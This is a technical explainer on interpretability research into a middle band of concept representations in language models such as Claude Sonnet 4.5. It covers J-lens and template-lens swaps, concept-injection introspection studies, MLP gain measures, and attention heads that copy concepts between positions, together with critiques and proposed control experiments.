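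Other failures come from the lens's single-token vocabulary. Sonnet 4.5 outputs "Russian" as the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Editing only the first token of "Tchaikovsky" with the J-lens can't change this answer, but replacing Tchaikovsky's template-lens vector with Beethoven's changed it to "German". In a test with 112 concept pairs, J-lens swaps were much less successful when names had several tokens, but template-lens swaps were not. A failed J-lens swap is therefore poor evidence that the middle band lacks a concept.

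### Injecting concepts at different layers

Most swaps cover many layers, but the arithmetic test on Opus 4.5 edited one layer at a time. Other researchers have varied the layer where they inject a whole concept.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added concept vectors to the activations of nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. One vector was the difference between the activations for text in capitals and ordinary text. With it added, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept.

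The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Even there, at a suitable injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept only about 20% of the time. They gave no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

In another test, Lindsey forced an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the best layer in the previous test, so even within one model, the best depth depends on what the model has to do with the concept.

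In Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, the best layer for detecting and naming injected concepts was layer 37, about 60% of the way through. Both this depth and Lindsey's two-thirds are close to L65, the midpoint of the band in Sonnet 4.5.

This agreement is only modest evidence for the band. Injecting a concept would probably work best somewhere in the middle of any model, because many layers can transform or cancel an early injection before the model reports it, and few layers remain to turn a late one into a report. Finding the band's edges would also require testing where injections start and stop working, not just which layer works best. Lindsey helped to develop the J-lens, so the two lines of work at Anthropic are not fully independent.

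A model may not need to identify a concept to detect that it was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open models and found that the models could detect something unusual without reliably naming it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to guess the correct concept. The layer where detection works best may therefore be where the model is most sensitive to a disturbance, which is not necessarily where the concept is most usable.

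A yes-or-no question also complicates the test, because an injection could make the model more likely to say yes to anything. Asking the model to name the concept is a better test of content. In their version, Gurnee and colleagues supplied the claim of detection themselves and measured only whether the model named the right concept.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that the model detected injected concepts best when it took the role of a trained assistant, and concluded that later training largely brings out this ability. The J-space, by contrast, is already present in a base model that has learned only to predict text. A base model could therefore fail an injection test at every layer and still have a middle band that it uses for reasoning. Swapping an intermediate concept in a two-hop question would test for that band more directly, because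 the model only has to complete a sentence, not answer questions about itself.

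## How MLP blocks amplify concept directions in the middle band

A coordinate swap tests one concept on one task. Researchers can also examine a model's weights and measure how strongly a layer responds to a whole class of directions. Gurnee and colleagues did this in Sonnet 4.5 to find out whether later MLP blocks respond more to reportable concepts than to other content.

### Measuring MLP gain

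Take a unit vector *v* for some direction at layer ℓ, feed it alone into the MLP block *M* of layer ℓ+1, and measure the length of the output. A random direction also produces some output, because it overlaps slightly with every neuron's input weights. The MLP gain therefore divides by the median output length for random unit vectors *r*:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert M_{\ell+1}(v)\rVert}{\text{median}_r\,\lVert M_{\ell+1}(r)\rVert}.$$

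If the output for *v* has length 5 and the median length for random directions is 0.5, the gain is 10. A gain of 1 means the block responds as strongly to *v* as to a typical random direction.

The median gain of 2,000 J-lens vectors at each sampled layer is near 1 before the band, rises through the band to about 10, and falls again in the last layers. For comparison, the output weights of single neurons in layer ℓ, which are directions the model actually writes along, have a gain near 1 at every depth.

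Single neurons are a weak comparison, though. A model may need many neurons to write one concept, so one neuron's output weights may be a fragment that no later block uses. The low gain of single neurons therefore doesn't show how much MLP blocks would amplify a complete but unreportable representation, such as verb tense.

The low gain of J-lens vectors before the band is also hard to interpret, because the lens may fail in those layers. If its vectors point in the wrong directions, their gain will be low even when the blocks respond strongly to real concepts.

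### SAE features with high and low lens-kurtosis

The researchers repeated the measurement on SAE features sorted by lens-kurtosis, a measure of how sharply a direction's lens scores peak on a few tokens. They drew 2,000 features from each of six groups: the top 1%, the next 4%, the next 5%, the next 10%, the next 30% and the bottom half.

The top group had the highest gain, and the bottom half stayed near 1. This is a better comparison than one against single neurons because all the features come from the same kind of dictionary, which an SAE learned by reconstructing the model's activations. If MLP blocks responded to anything the model represents, all six groups should have had gains well above 1.

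In the early layers of the band, the top group had even higher gain than the J-lens vectors. The researchers suggest that these features lie closer to the directions the model uses, because each J-lens vector has to stand for a single token. The feature for numeric limits, for example, lines up with several forms of "limit". If the researchers are right, the J-lens curve understates how strongly blocks early in the band respond to concepts.

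The top group can contain output features as well as concept features, so its gain in later layers may partly reflect the model preparing its output.

### Which directions neurons read and write

A block could have a high gain because a few neurons respond very strongly or because many respond moderately. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also compared individual neurons' weights with the same six groups of features. They used input weights to test what neurons read and output weights to test what they write.

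For each neuron, they found the feature whose direction had the highest cosine similarity with the neuron's weights and noted which group that feature came from. A single match proves little, because in 10,000 dimensions the best of 12,000 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.04 with a given neuron, four times the typical value for one random direction. But if the matches arose by chance, each of the six equal-sized groups would receive about one-sixth of them.

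On the reading side, up to 42% of neurons in a layer had their best match in the top group, and 6% had theirs in the bottom half. The other groups fell between these two figures in order of lens-kurtosis.

The test shows that neurons tend to match a typical high-kurtosis feature better than a typical low-kurtosis one, but the 42% is not the share of neurons that read concepts. The test drew 2,000 features each from the top 1% and the bottom half, although in a dictionary of a million features those groups contain 10,000 and 500,000. If it had compared neurons against the whole dictionary, many more of the best matches would probably have been in the bottom half.

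Another version of the test used no SAE features. Each neuron could match either a J-lens vector or one of an equal number of weight directions from neurons in adjacent layers. The share of neurons that matched a J-lens vector rose from about 15% before the band to 60–65% inside it.

The share would be 50% by chance, so the preference inside the band is modest, and most of the rise comes from the very low starting point. We would expect that low start if early J-lens vectors crowd into a small subspace, because they then leave most directions for the other pool to match. Part of the rise may therefore reflect a change in the lens vectors rather than in what neurons read.

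The researchers also measured how strongly each direction connects to neurons in total. They set a threshold τ that only 0.1% of neuron weights exceed in similarity with a random direction, then added up the squared similarities above it:

$$E(v) = \sum_{i:\,|\cos(w_i,v)|>\tau} \cos(w_i,v)^2.$$

They divide this sum by the same sum for random directions and call the result the tail energy ratio. Suppose a layer has 40,000 neurons and the residual stream has 10,000 dimensions. For a random direction, about 40 neurons pass the threshold, and their squared similarities add up to about 0.05. If another 100 neurons each have a similarity of 0.1 with *v*, they add 1 to the sum, and the ratio is about 21. Four neurons with a similarity of 0.5 would also add 1, so the ratio measures the total strength of the connections but not how many neurons share it.

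The results followed the same order. Features with higher lens-kurtosis had higher ratios on both the reading and the writing side. J-lens vectors had ratios well above 1, while the ratios for the weight directions of single neurons stayed at about 1.

### Early reading and late writing

Neurons' preference for reading high-kurtosis features appears where the band begins and peaks in its early layers, while their preference for writing them peaks late in the band. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many components read a concept as soon as it forms, and that writing is most common where the model prepares its response.

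Reading can peak before writing, even though something has to write a concept before anything can read it. The peaks show where each preference is strongest, not where it starts. A few early writers can also supply many later readers, and attention heads can copy a concept in from another position.

The late peak in writing could include many neurons that promote the next word, because output features also have high lens-kurtosis. This would fit the experiment on naming and avoiding a word, where the direction for "France" acted late in the band as a signal to say the word.

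MLP gain keeps rising through the middle band after neurons' preference for reading concept directions has peaked. This can happen because the reading measure, cosine similarity, ignores the lengths of the weight vectors, while gain depends on those lengths and on what the responding neurons write. A later block could therefore have fewer matching neurons and still produce a larger output.

The neuron tests suggest that the layers with the most neurons set up to read a concept are in the early part of the band, where the logit lens is a poor guide.

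### An unnatural input

In normal use, an MLP block never receives one direction alone. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call gain a first approximation and note that the real response may depend on what else the activation contains.

The size of the input matters too. Transformers usually normalise the residual stream before the MLP block. A normalised *v* is about as long as a real activation, but its entire length lies along one concept. In a real activation in the band, the J-space part explains at most 10% of the variance, and about 25 J-lens vectors share it. If these vectors were orthogonal and contributed equally, each would account for 0.4% of the variance and about 6% of the length. The test would then give the block about 16 times as much of the concept as it normally receives. Without normalisation, *v* has length 1, which may be far from what the block's neurons normally receive.

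A neuron's response isn't proportional to its input, so a result at one strength may not hold at another. For example, a neuron might output zero until its input reaches 1, and the input minus 1 above that. If a concept alone supplies an input of 10, the output is 9. At 6% of that strength, the concept supplies 0.6, which is too little to produce any output by itself. But if the rest of the activation already supplies 1.5, adding the concept raises the output from 0.5 to 1.1. The gain test can't show which of these cases is typical.

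A more natural test would add a small amount ε of the direction to real activations *h* and measure how much the block's output changes:

$$\lVert M(h+\varepsilon v) - M(h)\rVert,$$

again relative to random directions. (Here *M* includes the normalisation.)

The word "amplify" can also mislead, because gain measures the length of the output and ignores its direction. Given the direction for France, a block might add more of it, add the direction for Paris, or add the negative of the France direction and so erase it. All three could have a gain of 10. The cosine similarity between *M(v)* and *v* would distinguish strengthening from erasing.

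### Why the measure is partly circular

J-lens vectors come from the derivatives of the later layers, which gave them a built-in advantage in the naming tests. A similar problem affects MLP gain. A push that later layers amplify tends to change the scores more, so these vectors probably favour directions to which later layers respond.

A simplified model makes the connection explicit. The derivation below is an inference from the definitions, not a measurement. Leave out attention and normalisation, and assume that the derivatives of different layers vary independently across contexts. Let neuron *i* in the next MLP block have input weights $w_i$, output weights $o_i$ and an average slope $s_i$, which is how fast its activation rises with its input. By the chain rule, a token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ is then

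$$v_\ell = v_{\ell+1} + \sum_i s_i\,(o_i\cdot v_{\ell+1})\,w_i.$$

The sum consists of the input weights of the same neurons whose response the gain test measures. Neurons whose output promotes the token more contribute more to the sum.

For example, suppose $v_{\ell+1}$ has length 1 and only one neuron matters. Its input weights have length 1 and are at right angles to $v_{\ell+1}$, its slope is 0.5, and $o\cdot v_{\ell+1}$ is also 0.5. Then $v_\ell$ is $v_{\ell+1}$ plus 0.25 times the neuron's input weights, and its cosine similarity with those weights is about 0.24. Two random vectors in 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in size. The J-lens vector $v_\ell$ would have this overlap with the input weights even if no earlier layer wrote along $v_\ell$.

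Ostrow and colleagues reached a related conclusion without assuming a particular architecture. They broke the average Jacobian into pairs of directions. A change along an input direction $q_i$ produces a change along an output direction $p_i$, multiplied by a strength $\sigma_i$. The J-lens vector for a token with unembedding vector $u_w$ is then

$$v_w = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(p_i\cdot u_w)\,q_i.$$

If two input directions have strengths of 3 and 1 and their outputs match the token equally well, the stronger one supplies 90% of the squared length of that part of the vector. The researchers note that the lens's bias toward such directions may not be large, especially near the output. They tested the theory on small models trained on artificial sequences. The theory covers growth all the way to the final layer, so applying it to the next MLP block's response is a further inference.

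The check on SAE features reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. SAE feature directions come from reconstructing activations, without using the later layers' derivatives. But lens-kurtosis depends on the average Jacobian, so sorting by it selects the features that line up with J-lens vectors. Those features could have a high gain partly because of this selection.

Several results suggest that circularity doesn't fully explain the high gain. The lens is built the same way at every layer, yet J-lens vectors had a gain near 1 before the band, so the definition alone doesn't guarantee a high gain. This evidence is only partial, since the lens may fail in those layers for other reasons. Early in the band, the top SAE features also had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors, although the two are only approximately aligned. Each J-lens vector also reflects all the later layers, so the next MLP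 block may account for only a small part of it.

The writing results are less vulnerable to this circularity. The J-lens vector at layer ℓ comes from the derivatives of the layers after ℓ, so its formula doesn't include the output weights of the layer before ℓ, which the writing test uses. The circular term therefore can't produce the alignment between those weights and the J-lens vector.

Training could produce this alignment, however. Each update to a neuron's output weights depends on how a change in the residual stream would affect the model's errors, and that effect passes through the same later layers. Neel Nanda, in his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, suggests something similar for concept directions in general. Components have to use the same direction for a given concept, but it doesn't matter which one. A slight initial alignment with the output direction for the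 concept's name could grow over many updates, while other directions cancel out. On this account, the alignment is a real property of the model that ordinary training can explain.

Nanda accepts that the model has a working memory for intermediate concepts but isn't convinced of all the finer claims about its structure. He suspects that some of the evidence has other explanations or won't hold in other models. He lists the CKA analysis, but not MLP gain, among the experiments replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B.

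Even a fair measure of gain would not establish broadcast in the sense used in global workspace theory. In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors point out that, in the traditional theory, information in the workspace reaches every specialised module. Anthropic's evidence doesn't show that a language model has clearly separate modules. Preferential treatment by MLP neurons could explain why concepts have a wide influence, which is a weaker claim than broadcast to every module.

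### Controls that would settle it

The most direct control would be to randomly rotate the unembedding vectors, multiply them by the transposed average Jacobian $J_\ell^\top$ as usual, and measure the gain of the resulting directions. These directions would still tend to have a large effect on the final layer, but they would no longer correspond to words. If their gain were also about 10, high gain would be a property of influential directions in general. If it were much lower, the blocks would be responding to something specific to nameable concepts.

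The order of the steps matters because rotating finished J-lens vectors, as Gurnee and colleagues did for a control in their tests of attention heads, also removes any relation to the later layers' weights. The MLP gain of such vectors should be about 1 whichever explanation is right.

Another control would be to leave the next MLP block out of the derivative when computing the lens, which would remove that block's input weights from the sum above. If the gain stayed near 10, that part of the circularity could not explain it.

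Researchers could also avoid derivatives by using the concept vectors from the "Tell me about [concept]" prompts, which are differences between average activations. The same method could produce vectors for properties the model represents but rarely names, such as verb tense. If the concept vectors had a higher gain inside the band than outside it, the J-lens could not have caused the difference. Template-lens vectors would be less suitable because, for Gaussian activations, they approximate J-lens vectors.

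## How attention heads copy concept content between positions

An MLP block processes each position separately, so only attention heads can copy a concept from one token to another. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether some heads specialise in this by scoring heads based on their weights and then switching off the ones that scored best.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

An attention head has two parts. The query and key matrices, or QK circuit, determine how much weight the head gives at position *t* to each position *s* up to that point:

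$$a_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of dimensions in the query, and the softmax makes the weights add up to 1. The value and output matrices, or OV circuit, determine what the head moves. Writing their product as $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ and leaving out normalisation, the head adds

$$\sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\,W_{OV}\,h_s$$

to the residual stream at *t*.

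Suppose a head at "is" gives a weight of 0.9 to the position of "France". If $W_{OV}$ leaves the France direction unchanged, the head copies 90% of it to "is". If $W_{OV}$ maps that direction to zero, the head copies none of it, even with the same attention pattern. We therefore can't tell from attention patterns alone which heads copy concepts.

The researchers labeled what one head attends to and what it moves by combining each of its matrices with the J-lens and listing the words that stood out. The query matrix gave British spellings such as "colour" and "centre", and the key matrix gave a mixture of British spellings and country names. The value and output matrices gave words such as "Australian" and "Canadian". In real text, the head attended from British spellings back to nearby names of Commonwealth countries. It seems to use spelling to determine where it attends, and to move information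 about nationality.

They also calculated how strongly each head in a layer responds to a given direction through a given matrix, then took the variance of these responses across heads, scaled so that a random direction scores 1. The variance is high when a few heads respond strongly and the rest barely respond. Directions aligned with the J-space scored far higher than other directions on the value and output matrices, but exceeded the random level by less on the query and key matrices. This suggests that concepts serve mainly as the content heads move, and that the signals determining where heads attend are less closely aligned with the J-space.

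The same test gives some extra support for where the band starts. At the start of the band, the weight directions of single MLP neurons scored moderately above the random level, then fell back soon after. That calculation uses only the network's weights, so a failure of the lens can't explain the change.

### Two scores for broadcast heads

To find individual heads that copy concepts, the researchers used two scores. OV gain measures how strongly a head responds to a set *P* of unit directions, compared with random directions *r*:

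$$\text{gain}(H) = \frac{\text{mean}_{v\in P}\,\lVert W_{OV}\,v\rVert}{\text{mean}_{r}\,\lVert W_{OV}\,r\rVert}.$$

A head could have a high gain while turning every concept into a different one. Label preservation therefore measures whether the output for a direction still points towards that direction. For each $v_i$, the researchers compare the head's output $W_{OV}v_i$ with every direction in the set and note the rank of $v_i$ by cosine similarity. The average of one over these ranks is the mean reciprocal rank:

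$$\text{MRR}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}.$$

Suppose the set contains France, banana and Spain. The head's output for France is closest to France, and its output for banana is closest to banana, so both have rank 1. Its output for Spain is closest to France and second closest to Spain, so Spain has rank 2. The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.83.

With only three directions, that score is not impressive, because random ranking would average 0.61. With 2,000 directions, it would average about 0.004. The researchers also compare each head's score with its score on random directions, so a head that copies everything equally well scores zero. A head that writes the negative of each concept also scores badly, because the original direction then ranks last. The score therefore distinguishes copying from erasing, which MLP gain can't do.

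A broadcast head has to do well on both scores. The researchers rank the heads in the band on each score, keep each head's worse rank, and select the best 1%. A head that comes 3rd for gain and 40th for label preservation counts as 40th, behind one that comes 12th and 15th and so counts as 15th.

### What the controls rule out

This rule always selects 1% of the heads, even for directions that no head copies well. The evidence comes from comparing the selected heads' scores with those of heads selected in the same way for other directions.

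The researchers repeated the selection for six sets: the J-lens vectors, a randomly rotated copy of them, three groups of SAE features that differ in lens-kurtosis, and the output weights of MLP neurons. The heads selected for the J-lens vectors were clearly separate from those for every other set on both scores. Among the SAE features, the group with the highest lens-kurtosis had the best-scoring heads. Heads for the middle group, the neuron weights and the rotated vectors scored much lower.

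The rotation turns all the J-lens vectors together, so the angles between them stay the same. "France" and "Spain" are still close, and the set still fills the same number of dimensions. If the heads had scored well only because of the shape of the set, they should have scored equally well on the rotated copy. The circularity objection to MLP gain applies here too, and the control doesn't rule it out, because rotation also breaks any link between the vectors and the later layers' weights.

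### Why the heads lie early in the band

The heads selected for the J-lens vectors are concentrated in the first half of the band. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the vectors having a lower effective dimension there than in the second half.

A head's OV circuit can carry only as many independent directions as its value vectors have dimensions. Suppose the value vectors have 128 dimensions and the residual stream has 4,096. A single head can then carry at most a quarter of the concept vectors' variance if they spread evenly over 512 dimensions, and about 3% if they spread evenly over all 4,096.

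Both scores are averages over J-lens vectors for many different words, so a head that copied country names perfectly and nothing else would score badly. Later in the band, where the vectors spread over more dimensions, many specialised heads might share the copying. The scores would then make copying look rarer there than it is.

### Switching the heads off

To test what the broadcast heads do, the researchers set their outputs to zero at every position. As a control, they did the same with five random sets containing equal numbers of heads from the same layers.

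| Measure | Broadcast heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 lens tokens that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the model's top next-token prediction changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 with all heads on) | 0.09 | Slightly above 0.54 |
| Fall in experiential language, as a share of the fall from removing J-space content | About a third | Almost none |

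At those layers, about 17 of the 25 words remain without the broadcast heads, compared with 21 or 22 without the random ones. The next-token prediction rarely changes in either case. The researchers conclude that these heads mainly change what the J-space holds and have little direct effect on the next token. This fits their earlier finding that most predictions on ordinary text don't depend much on the J-space.

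The drop in reports of an injected concept is the most direct evidence of copying between positions. The researchers inject the concept while the model reads the user's message, and the model names it later in its reply, so something has to carry the concept from the message to the reply. But this is a favourable case, because the researchers selected the heads for the same kind of direction that they inject.

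The random heads matched the broadcast heads in number and layer, but not necessarily in how much they write to the residual stream. If the broadcast heads write more, removing them would disturb the readout more, regardless of what content they carry. Random heads with equally large outputs would be a stricter control. Removing the broadcast heads also leaves most of the readout intact, so either other heads must copy some of the content or the model must recompute it at each position.

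### Function-vector heads

Other researchers had already found small groups of heads that carry information between positions. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave models several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word for the model to answer. The researchers averaged each head's output at the last token over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

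In GPT-J, an older open model with 448 heads, the ten heads with the highest scores were mostly in the early-middle layers. Summing these heads' average outputs on a task gives one vector for that task, called a function vector. Adding this vector at layer 9 of 28, in prompts with no examples, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding it in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that later layers have to act on it.

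When Todd and colleagues decoded function vectors into the vocabulary, they often found words from the task's range of possible answers. But those words don't capture all the information a function vector needs.

Hendel and colleagues proposed a related idea, task vectors, in 2023. Task vectors come directly from the residual stream, without a search for important heads (*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, 2026). *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the two methods extract similar representations. Both kinds of vector tended to work only when taken from key tokens, such as the colon before an answer.

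Gurnee and colleagues point out that the heads carrying these vectors lie at similar depths to broadcast heads. The two groups could still be different heads. For example, a head that turned a list of word pairs into the instruction "give the opposite" would be a good function-vector head, but it could score badly on label preservation because it changes what it reads.

Counting shared heads is also less informative than it sounds. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. The top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five.

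In a model with 1,024 heads, each group has about 20 heads, and two random groups of that size would share 0.4 heads on average. Finding no overlap is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of head are unrelated. In most of the models, function-vector heads scored higher as induction heads than about 90% to 95% of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt also found that some function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training.

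They then removed only the induction heads that were not among the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed learning from examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads that were not top induction heads still did substantial harm. Removal tests like this can separate the roles of two related groups of heads better than counting the heads they share.

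Different methods of finding function-vector heads can select different heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected them by how much their outputs on a task differ from their usual outputs. On a language task, this method and Todd and colleagues' method had two heads out of ten in common.

Heads with different names can do similar work. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which help models follow abstract rules. Like function-vector heads, they lie in intermediate layers and attend mainly to the last item in each example. After comparing scores for the two types of head, the researchers concluded that the outputs of symbolic induction heads can be thought of as function vectors.

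### Heads that connect text and images

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. They gave it six-panel comic strips and asked about one panel at a time. They selected the 100 heads, out of 1,152, whose attention best followed the panel being asked about. When they forced these heads to attend to a different panel, the model described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The same edit to random heads didn't redirect the answer.

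Gurnee and colleagues speculate that these gaze heads may play a similar role to broadcast heads. The experiment changes where the heads attend but doesn't test whether they faithfully copy the content there. Most gaze heads are in layers 20 to 28 of 36, about 56% to 78% of the way through the model, so many lie deeper than the first half of Sonnet 4.5's band.

A follow-up experiment found a closer match. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter in a particular shape, such as the star. At the word "star", one group of heads identified the panel containing that shape. Sixteen others, called relay heads, copied the panel's location to the colon where the answer begins.

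When the researchers blocked the relay heads' attention from the colon to the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads. In another test, they changed the location stored at the shape's name and let only the relay heads read the change. The answer then switched to the letter in the new location in 89.0% of cases. So these heads were necessary and largely sufficient for copying the location information.

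In Qwen3-VL-8B, relay heads are mostly in layers 19 to 23, about 53% to 64% of the way through the model. That range would fall in the first half of the band if the band had the same boundaries as in Sonnet 4.5. But a position in an image may not have a one-word name, so a relay head could work well and still score badly on J-lens vectors.

Gandikota and colleagues also selected image-reading heads by their effect on the answer instead of by where they attend. These heads read the location better than heads selected by attention, and had more control over the answer on their own. Nobody seems to have measured how many broadcast heads are also function-vector, gaze or relay heads.

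Someone could do this on an open model, since computing the broadcast scores takes only the weights and a J-lens. If Sonnet 4.5's boundaries were applied to Qwen3-VL-8B, the band would contain about 620 heads, and the top 1% by broadcast score would be six heads. Even if all 100 gaze heads lay in the band, only about one of those six would be a gaze head by chance. Switching off the shared and unshared heads separately would show whether the overlap matters.

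### What copying does for the band

Copying lets a later position use a concept without recomputing it. In the Michael Jordan example, a head at "of" can copy "basketball" from the token "Jordan".

A head can read only what earlier layers have written. If "basketball" forms at the token "Jordan" in L50, heads before L50 cannot copy it to other positions. Copying a concept early in the band leaves many layers to use it, which may be one reason to have broadcast heads there.

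The same limit prevents a model from keeping a running record by passing it from one token to the next. Gandikota and colleagues point out that each transfer uses at least one layer, so the model would soon run out of layers. When Qwen3-VL-8B listed the letters in several panels, it instead recomputed its place in the list at each comma from the letters it had already written.

Attention can also reach any earlier position directly. The J-space at one position holds only a few dozen active vectors, but a concept that drops out can return when it is relevant to a later token, because the earlier vectors are still available. Gurnee and colleagues contrast this with human working memory, which fades within seconds, and suggest that J-space contents may therefore change more abruptly from token to token than human thoughts do over time.

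### What brings a concept into the band

Copying can spread a concept that is already in the J-space, but it doesn't explain how the concept got there. Broadcast heads score well because they leave J-lens directions largely unchanged, so something else must first write the concept along those directions. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what does this, which is the largest gap in their account.

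The task affects which information enters the readout. In the line-length experiment, numbers appeared there when Sonnet 4.5 had to report the line length, but not when it only had to break its lines in the right place. The researchers take this as a sign that something like human attention selects which information becomes available for report.

Bogdan and Lindsey found a similar division. A model can store the same fact about a person in one format while the text is about that person and in another format afterwards, but it can answer direct questions only from the first format. Bringing a fact into the J-space may therefore require changing its format, not just copying it.

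Function vectors suggest a hypothesis for how this could work. A few heads might carry a representation of the task, such as "report the line length", to the tokens of the passage, where later MLP blocks would write the count in a form the model can express in words. The J-lens might show little of the selection process, since the signals that determine where heads attend are less aligned with the J-space than the content the heads move.

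Researchers could test this idea with activation patching. They would run the same passage with both instructions, copy one head's output at a time from the reporting run into the continuation run, and check whether numbers appear in the readout. If patching a small group of heads made numbers appear, that group would be a good candidate for the mechanism. If no small group worked, the selection might happen in the MLP blocks or be spread across many components.
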